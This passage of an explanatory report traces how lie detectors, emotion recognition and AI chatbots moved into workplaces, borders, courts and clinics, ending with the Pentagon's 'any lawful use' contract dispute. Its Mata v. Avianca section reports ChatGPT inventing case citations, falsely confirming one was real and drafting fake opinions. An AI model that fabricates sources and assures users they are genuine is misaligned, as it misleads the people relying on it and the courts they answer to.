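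Most tests compare reactions to two kinds of question. A relevant question concerns the matter under investigation, such as "Did you take the money?" A comparison question makes nearly everyone uneasy, such as "Have you ever lied to someone who trusted you?" In theory a liar reacts more strongly to the relevant question and a truthful person to the comparison question.

*7-Position Scale at DoDPI* (Swinford, 1999) describes the scoring method that the US Defense Department taught its polygraph examiners. For each pair of comparison and relevant questions, the examiner scores each signal from +3 to −3, with a minus score when the relevant question produced the stronger reaction. Suppose the skin trace rises three chart divisions after the comparison question and seven after the relevant one. The larger reaction is between two and three times the smaller, so the score is −1. If blood pressure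 rises two divisions more after the relevant question, it scores −2, and if breathing shows no difference, it scores 0. The total for the pair is −3. The examiner repeats the questions several times and adds up the scores. In one common format, a total of −6 or lower means deception, +6 or higher means no deception, and anything in between is inconclusive.

The theory is weak because truthful people can also react strongly, out of fear that the examiner won't believe them. The National Research Council found evidence that this happens especially to members of stigmatised groups and to people already under suspicion. Computers haven't removed the problem. The Council's committee found it easy to build programs that perfectly separated liars from truth-tellers in the real criminal cases it worked with, but such programs often did worse on new cases. Burgess had made the mistake of testing his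 parole tables on the same men whose records he had used to build them. The makers of PolyScore, a leading scoring program, kept its method secret, as Northpointe did with COMPAS.

### From the police to the banks

John Larson, who worked for the police in Berkeley, California, had tested suspects in hundreds of criminal cases by 1923, according to Ansley's *Development of Deception Criteria Prior to 1950* (1999). His younger colleague Leonarde Keeler took the technique into business, and in the 1930s he tested the staff of Chicago banks to find out who had been stealing. In 1946 he began testing workers at Oak Ridge, the atomic plant in Tennessee, and the CIA adopted the polygraph soon afterwards.

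The polygraph therefore spread downward from detectives to banks, and Keeler's career is good evidence that one use led to the other. But testing a whole workforce with no particular crime in mind is more like his work for the banks than like police interrogation, so that practice probably spread upward, from banks to the agencies guarding nuclear secrets.

By the 1980s, shops, banks and restaurant chains were giving lie detector tests to large numbers of applicants and employees. Opening a U.S. Senate hearing, Edward Kennedy cited experts' projections of more than two million tests a year, the "vast bulk" of them by private employers. The Department of Justice argued against a federal law, telling Congress that 34 states and the District of Columbia already had laws on polygraphs or other honesty tests. It objected because regulation had been the states' job, not because it thought employers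 needed the tests.

Congress passed the *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* anyway, "to prevent the denial of employment opportunities". Cross (1989), in *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988*, gives its grounds as employees' rights and doubts about the polygraph's reliability. The Act stops most private employers from asking applicants or staff to take any lie detector test, including voice stress analysis, or punishing them for refusing. It has four main exemptions:

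- Federal, state and local governments may test their own employees, and federal security agencies may test those of certain contractors.
- Firms that supply armoured cars, alarms or guards may test some job applicants.
- Companies that make or distribute controlled drugs may test applicants who would have access to the drugs, and staff in some investigations.
- Any employer may ask an employee to take a polygraph test while investigating a specific loss, such as a theft, if the employee had access to the property and the employer has a reasonable suspicion.

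The exemptions for private employers came with safeguards. Examiners must show people the questions in advance and let them stop at any time, and they may not ask about religion, politics or union membership. An employer can't dismiss a suspected thief on the test result alone. The Act doesn't require government employers to follow any of these rules.

According to Cross, the law eliminated 85% of the tests then being given. Some employers still wanted to screen workers and turned to written honesty questionnaires, which the Act doesn't cover. Federal agencies kept testing for decades, but private employers did not regain permission to do the same in that time. This is strong evidence that a law can stop a practice from spreading from high-stakes to ordinary uses, at least when the method is slow, needs a trained examiner and is hard to use secretly.

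### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The National Research Council reviewed 57 studies of the polygraph's accuracy and concluded that tests about a specific incident could tell lying from truth-telling "well above chance, though well below perfection". To show why screening is harder, the Council imagined an agency with 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and assumed a more accurate polygraph than it expected in practice. The agency could set the test either to catch most spies or to avoid accusing innocent people. The Council compared this agency with a group of 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty. The figures below for the suspects use the same error rates.

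| People tested | Setting | Guilty people who fail | Innocent people who fail | Share of those failing who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies | Catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies | Avoid false alarms | 2 | 39 | 5% |
| 10,000 suspects, 5,000 of them guilty | Catch most of the guilty | 4,000 | about 800 | 83% |
| 10,000 suspects, 5,000 of them guilty | Avoid false alarms | 1,000 | about 20 | 98% |

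The test is equally accurate for employees and suspects. It fails as a screening tool because spies are so rare that, even with a modest error rate, far more loyal staff than spies fail it. The Council noted that doctors also sometimes screen with imperfect tests, but they can usually follow up with a better one, and no better test for lying exists.

A failed test was stronger evidence of guilt for private employers. Suppose ten of a shop's 100 workers have stolen something. If the test is set to catch most of the guilty, about eight thieves and 14 honest workers would fail, so more than a third of those who failed would be guilty. That is still a very poor basis for sacking anyone, but it is far better than one in 200. Congress's concern about reliability can therefore explain why it restricted employers, but not why it exempted the agencies whose screening is least informative. Its exemption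 for investigating a specific loss does fit the evidence, because the Council later judged that kind of test the most accurate.

The Council saw one argument for screening that didn't depend on accuracy. People who believe the polygraph works may confess, or decide not to spy or apply for the job. The Council warned that trusting the polygraph can also lead an agency to relax its other precautions.

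### More tests in Washington

The Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, did act on the Council's findings. In October 2006 it stopped using polygraphs for screening unless it had a specific cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Other agencies tested more. The Defense Department gave 43,434 polygraph examinations in 2011, and the Federation of American Scientists calculated that its testing had more than doubled in a decade, excluding two intelligence agencies that the earlier figures omitted.

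Under the Anti-Border Corruption Act of 2010, applicants for law enforcement jobs at CBP, the border agency, must take a polygraph test. In June 2025 Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona introduced the *Border Patrol Recruitment Enhancement Act*, which would let the agency waive the test for former federal officers. His office says that each test costs $2,000 and that the tests can produce high rates of false positives.

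The purpose of testing has also widened. In February 2025 Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, ordered the first department-wide polygraph programme. Every test had to include a question about unauthorised contact with outside organisations, including the media and non-profits. The campaign site AntiPolygraph.org published the memo in *DHS Secretary Kristi Noem’s Anti-Leak Polygraph Directive Disclosed*. In NPR's *The FBI and other agencies are using polygraphs to find leakers*, a spokeswoman justifies the tests by calling the department a national security agency: "We can, should, and will polygraph personnel." That October, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) described a draft Pentagon plan, not yet approved, for random polygraphs.

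In August 2026 investigators gave polygraph tests to about 50 members of the Joint Staff, which supports the country's top military officers, over leaks that included information about a munitions shortage during the Iran war. Loving (2026) relays this from the *New York Times* in *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests*. CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* adds that some of the military's highest-ranking officials were tested.

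Leaks are more common than espionage, so a lie detector test for leakers should raise fewer false alarms per guilty person found than a test for spies. But the National Research Council gave a question about revealing classified information as its example of a vague question, because people may not know whether a past remark counts. Expanding spy screening to cover contacts with reporters is function creep, and it has stayed within government.

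### Software that reads emotions

Emotion recognition replaces the polygraph's sensors with a camera or microphone. A program trained on pictures that people have labelled finds a face in an image, measures features such as the brows and the corners of the mouth, and assigns a label such as "angry". Its difficulty is similar to the polygraph's, since no expression belongs to one emotion alone. A 2019 review led by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett found that people scowl in fewer than a third of the cases when they are angry, and also scowl when they aren't, for example when concentrating.

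The EU's AI Act bans using AI to infer people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban dates from 2 February 2025, and the Commission approved draft guidelines two days later (Marassi, 2025, *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*). It also covers recruitment and probation, according to HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*.

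The EU AI Act leaves many uses of emotion recognition lawful, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* stresses. The law firm CMS lists several examples from the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). A call centre may track its customers' emotions by voice, and an online language course may analyse its students' feelings. The ban also does not cover software that infers emotion from written text or detects physical states such as a pilot's fatigue.

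Police and border authorities may also use emotion recognition if other law permits. The Act classes it as high-risk, and separately lists as high-risk any AI that these authorities use as "polygraphs or similar tools". The Act's duties for such systems don't start until December 2027, so the ban on employers' use took effect nearly three years before the safeguards for suspects and travellers.

Congress exempted governments as employers from the American ban on lie detector tests, so an agency may test its own staff. The European AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work has no such exemption. A police chief may be able to use the technology on a suspect but cannot legally use it to monitor officers' moods.

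American law may also cover this software, because the 1988 Act applies to any similar device whose results someone uses to judge honesty. Massachusetts has its own ban on lie detectors at work. In 2023 a job applicant there sued the pharmacy chain CVS, alleging that software had analysed a video interview for signs of integrity. A federal judge let the case proceed in 2024, and the parties settled. Lawmakers had polygraphs in mind, but they wrote the ban broadly enough for a court to consider applying it to AI.

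### The virtual border guard

From 2016 to 2019 the EU spent about €4.5 million on iBorderCtrl, a research project with trials in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. Before a journey, a traveller would sit at a webcam and answer an animated border guard's questions on topics such as the contents of a suitcase. Software looked for tiny facial movements that its designers associated with lying and turned them into a risk score, which border guards could use to decide whom to check more closely. US border officials had tried a similar system, a talking kiosk called AVATAR, in Arizona around 2012.

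The main evidence that iBorderCtrl's lie detector worked was a laboratory test with 32 volunteers, in which it was right about three times in four. If it did as well at a border, and ten of every 10,000 travellers lied, it would flag about eight liars and 2,500 honest people. A reporter for *The Intercept* who tried it in 2019 answered 16 questions truthfully, and the system classed four answers as lies. Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament, sued for the project's documents, but the EU's courts let the research agency withhold information about the tool itself.

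Travellers took part in the trials voluntarily, and the system never became a routine check. In 2023, 404 Media reported that the US border agency CBP had used software to detect "sentiment and emotion" in social media posts. The EU's ban wouldn't cover this software even in a workplace, because it analyses text rather than faces or voices.

### Why employers face the stricter rule

Congress protected workers to stop people losing jobs, and the AI Act's preamble justifies its ban by the imbalance of power at work and in education, along with doubts about the science. The argument about power is sound, since few applicants can risk refusing a test. But asylum seekers and suspects are in an even weaker position, so an imbalance of power can't explain why the ban doesn't cover them.

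Governments defend their use of lie detectors as necessary. A missed spy can do far more damage than a dishonest cashier, which may justify tolerating more errors, but only if the test catches spies. By the National Research Council's figures, an agency that wants to catch most spies must also suspect more than 1,000 loyal people, and one that avoids this misses most of the spies. The Energy Department guards nuclear secrets yet gave up routine screening, which also weakens the claim that agencies need it.

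Who took part in writing the laws better explains why they restrict employers more than governments. American unions had lobbied against workplace polygraphs for years and had already won laws restricting them in more than 20 states. The unions accepted exemptions for particular industries to get the federal Act passed. The evidence is clearer in Europe, where the European Parliament voted in June 2023 for a ban on emotion recognition that covered police and border control as well as work and education. National governments, whose police and border forces it would have bound, negotiated those two fields out of the final text. Workers had organised advocates in both cases, while travellers and suspects had mainly digital rights groups and some members of parliament.

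The strictest rules don't always apply where the stakes are highest, though people often assume they do. France's 1978 law was harder on judges than on banks, but lie detection rules are looser for governments than for employers, and Illinois's biometric law binds companies and exempts the state. Part of the confusion is that "high stakes" can refer to what the person tested may lose or to what the public may lose if the test is skipped. The first is a reason for safeguards and the second is a reason to allow the test, which governments tend to emphasise when they write rules for themselves.

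Courts can extend a safeguard from private to public employers. California had protected private employees from compulsory polygraphs while exempting public employers. In 1986 the state's Supreme Court ruled that the city of Long Beach could not force its workers to take polygraph tests over missing money, citing their rights to privacy and equal protection. Two years later Congress exempted governments from the federal Act but left stricter state rules in force.

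## Chatbots in courtrooms and clinics

ChatGPT reached courts and clinics through individuals, whereas employers adopted polygraphs as company policy and governments paid for emotion software out of research budgets. OpenAI released the chatbot free to the public on 30 November 2022, and within months lawyers, judges and doctors were using it at work, mostly before their institutions had any rules about it. If everyday habits can carry a technology into high-stakes decisions, chatbots should be the clearest example.

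### The invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a serving cart had injured his knee on a flight to New York. In March 2023 his lawyers filed a brief citing several earlier decisions that supported his case, but neither the airline's lawyers nor the judge could find them. Steven Schwartz, who had done the research, had used ChatGPT, which he had heard about from his children, among others, and took for a kind of super search engine. He used the free consumer product because the firm's research subscription gave it only limited access to federal cases, as the researcher Damien Charlotin notes in *AI Hallucination Cases*, his database of such incidents.

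A chatbot writes by predicting which words are likely to come next. An American legal citation has a fixed form (the parties, a volume, a series of law reports, a page, a court and a year), so a chatbot can produce a convincing one for a case that does not exist. ChatGPT gave Schwartz a citation to *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, 925 F.3d 1339, supposedly a 2019 appeals court decision. That page is in the middle of an unrelated case from a different court. Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it answered yes. When the judge demanded copies of the decisions, the lawyers submitted texts that ChatGPT had also written.

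On 22 June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He was harsher about their refusal to admit the problem than about the original mistake. He didn't need a new rule, because lawyers who sign a filing in federal court already certify that existing law, or a reasonable argument for changing it, supports their claims. He concluded that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

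Castel wasn't the first judge to face the problem. Charlotin's list shows that Brazil's electoral court fined a lawyer in April 2023 for a filing that included a fable co-written with ChatGPT. In May an Australian court found that a man representing himself had cited fictitious authorities, perhaps with a chatbot's help, and in June a court in Maine dismissed a self-represented person's complaint over fabricated cases. These courts met the same problem within ten weeks because the same product had reached all of them. But *Mata* became the precedent that later courts cite, and Hicks reports that appeals courts now quote Castel's line to lawyers. The safeguard that spread from court to court was the old duty to check one's sources, applied to a new tool.

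### How common the invented citations are

Lawyers kept making similar mistakes after 2023, when the software developer Simon Willison assumed the story would deter them, as he recalls in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025). The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* put Charlotin's count at 129 cases around May 2025. The count reached 1,455 a year later and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but Hicks counts more than 800 that involve licensed lawyers.

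The number of new cases has started to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools. The latest counts will probably rise as he finds more cases, which may erase some of the fall. His total grew by 879 between 17 May and 23 November, but the quarterly figures suggest that only about 700 of those decisions date from that period, so he is evidently still adding older ones.

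The database also covers only cases in which a court noticed the problem and wrote about it. Even so, Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered. Federal trial courts in the United States alone receive roughly 300,000 civil cases a year. The mistakes that remain may be harder to spot. Hicks describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points a client didn't need to give up, or relied on real decisions that a court had since set aside.

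Meanwhile, lawyers' use of AI has grown quickly. *Texas attorneys' AI use more than doubled since 2024* (State Bar of Texas, 2026) reports that the share of Texas lawyers using it rose from 30% to 62%. Of those users, 63% used ChatGPT, while only 30% used the leading product made for lawyers. If lawyers elsewhere followed the same pattern, the chance that any one use ends in a fake citation must have fallen a good deal. *Handling Hallucinations* (UNC Law Library, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which research tools built for lawyers also gave false or misleading answers 17% to 33% of the time.

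People can now run into a chatbot without choosing to use one. A senior Crown prosecutor in Britain cited a non-existent precedent to the High Court. The reference came from an AI answer that appeared during an ordinary internet search, according to a *Guardian* report quoted by guestposter (2026) in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?*. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, by the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), lists 100 confirmed or suspected incidents of AI hallucinations or fake citations in Britain.

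### Judges who used chatbots

On 30 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, Juan Manuel Padilla, a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, ruled that an autistic child's family did not have to pay fees for the child's therapy. In his ruling, he quoted ChatGPT's answers to several questions, including whether the law exempted autistic minors from such fees.

Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the case in ruling T-323 of August 2024. It found no breach of due process, because Padilla had reached his decision from the law before he consulted the program. The Wisconsin judges who upheld Eric Loomis's sentence reasoned similarly, since in both cases a person had made the decision. But the Colombian court also required all judges to disclose any use of AI and its purpose, verify its output, protect personal data and never let AI replace their own reasoning. It ordered the judiciary's governing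 council to write guidelines, which the council did that December.

In July 2025 two American federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out serious errors, such as invented quotations. In letters to Senator Chuck Grassley that October, they explained that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case, against the judge's policy, and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search engine, in the other. Neither judge had decided to use a chatbot in his court, and both drafts had gone out before the usual checks.

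The best figures on how judges use AI come from Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*. In December 2025 they sent questions to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active federal judges they had identified, and 112 replied.

| Use of AI by US federal judges, December 2025 | Share of those who answered |
|---|---|
| Have used at least one AI tool in judicial work | 62% |
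| Use one at work every day or every week | 22% |
| Use AI outside work every day or every week | 38% |
| Have used a legal database's AI research tool (Westlaw) at work | 38% |
| Have used ChatGPT at work | 29% |
| Use AI for legal research | 30% |
| Use AI to draft orders, opinions or other filed documents | 2% |
| Use AI to make decisions | 2% |

Sampling error alone is about nine points either way for the first figure. The judges who replied may also differ from those who didn't. Enthusiasts might have been more likely to answer and secret users less likely, so the survey could overstate or understate use.

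Jaitley and colleagues also tested whether judges who use AI at home use it at work, and found a moderate association (0.355 on a scale from 0 to 1). This fits the idea that habits spread from ordinary to high-stakes uses, but a liking for new technology could explain both home and work use. The judges' comments are more revealing. One judge uses no AI tools but has a spouse who uses them and passes on research findings. Others read the AI summary that appears above their Google results. Yet judges used AI made for lawyers more often than general chatbots, and several allowed their clerks to use AI only inside databases the judges already trusted. Many judges therefore brought the habit of using AI from home but relied on professional suppliers for the tools they used at work.

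Some of the caution came from trying the tools. One judge's clerk wrote a legal memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI program to write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases cited in the AI's memo were fake.

Brazil is the clearest case of legal permission following habit. *Uso de IA pelos Tribunais e Juizes Brasileiros* (Justen, 2026) reports that about half of the country's judges and court staff had already tried generative AI when the National Council of Justice, which regulates the courts, surveyed them in 2024. In its 2025 rules, the council told courts to supply approved tools. If a court has none, judges may subscribe to a commercial chatbot themselves, according to Itabira Online, a local news site. The council thus made lawful what many judges were probably already doing. Justen suggests another cause, the huge backlog of cases in Brazilian courts, which would have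 pushed judges towards AI even if nobody had been using it at home.

Queiroz (2026), in *Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA*, explains, however, that judges may not use privately obtained tools for high-risk tasks such as weighing disputed evidence or applying the law to a particular case. A court's own system may do some of this work, with authorisation and human supervision. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary of England and Wales has taken a more general position. Its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published in October 2026, promises to adopt AI to support judicial decisions but not to replace them.

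### Who has to check and who has to disclose

On 30 May 2023, days after the *Mata* story reached the newspapers, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. Other judges issued similar orders. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi proposed its own certification requirement but dropped it in 2024, after lawyers objected that existing rules were enough.

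Rule-makers still disagree about whether AI needs special treatment. According to the UNC Law Library, a 2026 change to one southern state's rules requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that federal court officials are close to shelving their attempt to write AI rules, partly because they can't settle on a definition of AI.

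Judges have set looser rules for their own use of AI. Interim guidance for the federal courts in July 2025 told staff to verify AI output but only to consider disclosing its use. Queiroz notes that judges in Brazil may choose whether to tell the parties that AI helped write a ruling, although the court's computers must log its use for audits. *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* (Motta, 2026) reports from the council's data that only 5.5% of judges systematically disclose their use. Colombia's court chose the stricter rule, and was the only one of the three to start from a case in which the judge had openly quoted the chatbot.

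The duty to check sources spread to people without lawyers, but only in court. Someone who represents themselves in an American federal court signs filings under the same rule as Schwartz did and can lose the case for breaking it, but lacks the training or legal database subscription that makes the rule easy to follow. The Free Law Project, the non-profit Hicks writes for, helps a little with a free page that shows whether a cited case exists, though not whether it supports the argument. Outside court, people who ask a chatbot about a lease or a dismissal have no duty to check the answer.

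Attorney-client privilege hasn't extended to chatbot users either. It normally prevents the other side from obtaining what a client tells a lawyer in confidence. i24NEWS's *Courtroom 'hallucinations'* (2026) reports that a federal court in New York held that conversations with chatbots are not privileged. A person who describes a legal problem to a chatbot may therefore be creating evidence against themselves.

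### An eye test that had to pass a trial

AI entered medicine by two routes at once, and one of them required the maker to produce evidence before the first patient used the product. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and cause blindness, and many patients miss the yearly eye examination that would catch the damage. IDx, an Iowa company founded by the eye specialist Michael Abràmoff, built a program called IDx-DR for ordinary doctors' surgeries. A staff member photographs the patient's eyes, and the program, without a doctor interpreting the pictures, either refers the patient to a specialist or advises another test in 12 months.

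The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, agreed with IDx in advance that the program had to catch significantly more than 85% of patients with more than mild disease (its sensitivity) and correctly clear significantly more than 82.5% of the others (its specificity). The company enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Specialists at an independent reading centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes, and the researchers compared these grades with the program's results for the 819 patients with usable data.

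| Program's advice | Patients with more than mild disease | Other patients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| See a specialist | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Test again in 12 months | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

Sensitivity was 173 ÷ 198, or 87.4%, and specificity was 556 ÷ 621, or 89.5%. The published paper gives 87.2% and 90.7%, after correcting for the recruitment of extra high-risk patients. About a quarter of the people the program referred didn't need a referral, and about 4% of those it sent home should have seen a specialist. On 11 April 2018, the FDA authorised the program for adults with diabetes who had not yet been diagnosed with the eye disease, and only with one camera model.

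That decision made the next one easier through an explicit legal mechanism. Because no similar device existed, the FDA created a new category for software that diagnoses eye disease from retinal images. A later maker can win clearance by naming a product already in the category and showing that its own is substantially equivalent. Eyenuk's EyeArt followed in 2020 and AEYE Health's program in 2022. The category comes with conditions, including tests of clinical performance, so the safeguards spread to later products along with the permission. Volokh worried that later decision-makers forget the original qualifications, but that didn't happen here, probably because the FDA had written them into the rule.

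The precedent for autonomous diagnosis hasn't spread far beyond eye tests. The FDA has authorised more than a thousand devices that use AI, and most of them help a clinician who still makes the diagnosis. The eye test didn't spread widely through doctors' surgeries either. A study of American insurance claims found only about 15,000 uses of autonomous eye tests by mid-2023.

### How chatbots reached doctors and patients

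Doctors began using general chatbots without such a trial. A survey of about 1,000 British general practitioners in early 2024 found that one in five used generative AI in their work, most often ChatGPT. Some used it to write up appointments and others to suggest possible diagnoses. A larger survey for the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, found that 28% used AI tools of any kind in 2025. In the United States, the American Medical Association found that the share of doctors using AI for at least one task rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024, though this included software for notes and billing.

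Some of these tools are built for professionals but spread like consumer apps. OpenEvidence, a chatbot that answers clinical questions from medical journals, is free to verified American clinicians and makes its money from advertising. A doctor can start using it without asking the hospital. The company says more than 40% of American doctors use it every day.

Patients took up chatbots even faster. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said more than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. The new version lets users connect their medical records and data from fitness apps. Anthropic added similar connections to Claude within days. OpenAI says its product is meant to support medical care, not to diagnose or treat.

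A trial can test whether chatbots help patients, and researchers at Oxford ran one after the products were already in use. They gave about 1,300 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what the condition might be and where to seek help. On their own, the chatbots named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people using whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. The chatbot users left out symptoms or missed the right suggestion when the chatbot made it. The models dated from 2024 and newer ones are much stronger, but part of the failure came from how people and chatbots communicated, which tests of the models alone would not have shown. The trial of IDx-DR avoided this problem by having ordinary surgery staff take the pictures.

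Some evidence also supports using chatbots in clinics. OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, studied nearly 40,000 patient visits in 2025. Clinicians with an AI assistant that flagged possible errors made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The assistant was built into the clinics' own software, and Penda had coached staff to act on its warnings.

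As in the courts, professional duties still mostly apply only to professionals. Since 2025 California has required clinics that send patients AI-written messages about their health to disclose that AI wrote them and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed professional has read the message first. The rule doesn't cover answers people get by asking a chatbot directly. The federal medical privacy law applies to doctors, hospitals and insurers, but generally not to a chatbot company to which patients upload their own records. Chatbot makers' own warnings have also become rarer. Researchers led by Sonali Sharma found that the share of chatbots' answers to medical questions with a disclaimer fell from 26% in 2022 to about 1% in 2025.

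### Wellness product or medical device

Whether the FDA treats a product as a medical device depends largely on what its maker says it is for. Software intended to diagnose or treat a disease is a device. A low-risk product that only promotes a healthy lifestyle, such as a sleep tracker, is a "general wellness" product, which the FDA doesn't examine. In 2016 Congress also exempted some software that advises clinicians, if it doesn't analyse medical images and the clinician can review the basis for its advice. This exemption relies on clinicians to check the software's advice, though experiments have cast doubt on how alert such reviewers are. It doesn't cover software that advises patients.

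In January 2026 the FDA relaxed both policies. Wristbands that estimate blood pressure may now count as wellness products if their makers avoid medical claims. Six months earlier the agency had warned the company Whoop that its blood pressure feature was an unauthorised device. Software that gives a clinician a single recommendation can also now go unregulated when only one option makes medical sense.

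IDx-DR answers one question about one disease, and it needed a trial because IDx claimed it could do so. A general chatbot will answer the same question and any other, but its maker avoids a trial by not making that claim. Regulating products by their makers' claims made sense for wristbands, whose functions are few and known, but users decide what a chatbot is for.

Marty Makary, the commissioner who announced the changes, compared ChatGPT with Google as a source of information and said the agency wouldn't pursue individual wrong answers. Here an ordinary use did serve as a precedent for a riskier one. Schwartz had made the same comparison when he thought ChatGPT was a super search engine, and Clearview's chief executive had likened his own company to Google. The analogy is weak for chatbots too, because a search engine finds pages whose authors the reader can judge, while a chatbot writes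 its own answer.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has gone further than the FDA by letting software make a decision that the law normally reserves for a licensed professional. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot with Doctronic, a company whose chatbot can renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs for long-term conditions. The patient answers questions about their health, and the system checks the prescription history, then either renews the drug for $4 or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug or renew controlled substances, such as opioids and ADHD stimulants. Doctronic took out malpractice insurance for the system's decisions. Utah could do this because states regulate the practice of medicine, and a 2024 law lets its AI office suspend some state rules for companies that agree to conditions.

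Doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system could act alone. The review is a real safeguard, but the sample is small. If reviewers found no mistakes in 250 cases, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.2%, by the standard rule of dividing three by the number of cases. At that rate, 100,000 renewals would include about 1,200 mistakes, most of them probably minor. Doctronic also cited a comparison in which its treatment plans matched doctors' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. The company produced that figure itself, and urgent care is a different task from renewing a prescription.

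Utah does not appear to have relied on IDx-DR as a precedent. Different governments granted the two permissions under different laws, and Utah's argument was about patients who run out of medicine while waiting for a routine signature. The pilot's influence on later permissions is clearer. A few months later, Utah let a second company, Legion Health, use AI to renew a short list of psychiatric drugs, under the same law and with a similar period of human review. Each step was small, as Volokh's account would predict, and used an arrangement the state had already built.

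A bill introduced in Congress in January 2025 would allow AI to prescribe drugs in states that have authorised it, but only if the FDA has also approved, cleared or authorised the software.

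## "Any lawful use", a military contract term in civilian purchasing

Like regulators, the large AI companies limit what people may do with a chatbot, through usage policies that list the uses they forbid. In January 2026 the US Defense Department set out to remove such limits from its contracts, and two months later a civilian agency proposed similar wording for much of the rest of the government. Officials published the civilian wording at each stage, so this case of spread is easier to follow than most.

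### Anthropic's two limits

On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into the department's contracts for AI services. His memo also called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Under such a term, only the law and the department's own policies would limit what the military did with a model. One of those policies, Directive 3000.09, doesn't require a person to approve each strike.

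The order conflicted with the terms of Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. Its general usage policy barred customers from using Claude to design or use weapons or for many kinds of surveillance, but it had been loosening these rules for national-security customers. In June 2024 it announced contract exceptions that let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, but it kept its bans on weapons, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations. In 2025 it released Claude Gov, a set of models that refused less often to work with classified material, and that July the Pentagon awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI received similar contracts. By early 2026 Anthropic was describing military planning and cyber operations as accepted uses of Claude.

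Anthropic kept two limits on Claude's use, barring mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets with no person involved. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the weapons limit on grounds of reliability and acknowledged that such weapons might one day be necessary. He defended the surveillance limit by arguing that the law had not kept up with AI. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life, so a lawful use could still be one the company wanted to prevent.

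The Pentagon answered that it had no interest in either use, that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal, and that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. If the first two points were right, Anthropic's limits would have restricted the department little in normal times. The third is harder to dismiss because "mass surveillance" has no agreed definition, and officers may reasonably fear having to settle its meaning with a company's lawyers in the middle of an operation.

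Anthropic let the Pentagon's 27 February deadline pass. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and in early March the department formally labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The government had not publicly applied that label to an American company before.

### What the other companies accepted

According to Axios, xAI had already agreed to "all lawful use" for classified work. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Anthropic's refusal. Its contract allowed "all lawful purposes" but barred the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. That restriction mostly repeats rules the Pentagon already had, though OpenAI said the contract holds the Pentagon to those rules as they stood when OpenAI signed.

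After public criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. The ban resembled one of the two limits for which the Pentagon had just punished Anthropic. But the word "intentionally" made it looser than Anthropic's wording, and OpenAI had agreed to the principle of lawful use before asking for exceptions.

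The Information reported in April that Google had accepted "any lawful government purpose" for classified work. Its contract stated that the system was not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto lawful operations. In May the Pentagon announced agreements for its classified networks with a larger group including Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and SpaceX. Most of the industry had therefore accepted the military term, some companies with stated limits.

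### The wording in GSA's March draft

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies can order from, including its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue that ranges from furniture to software. Civilian agencies are its main customers, but the armed forces also use it, and state and local governments can order information technology from it.
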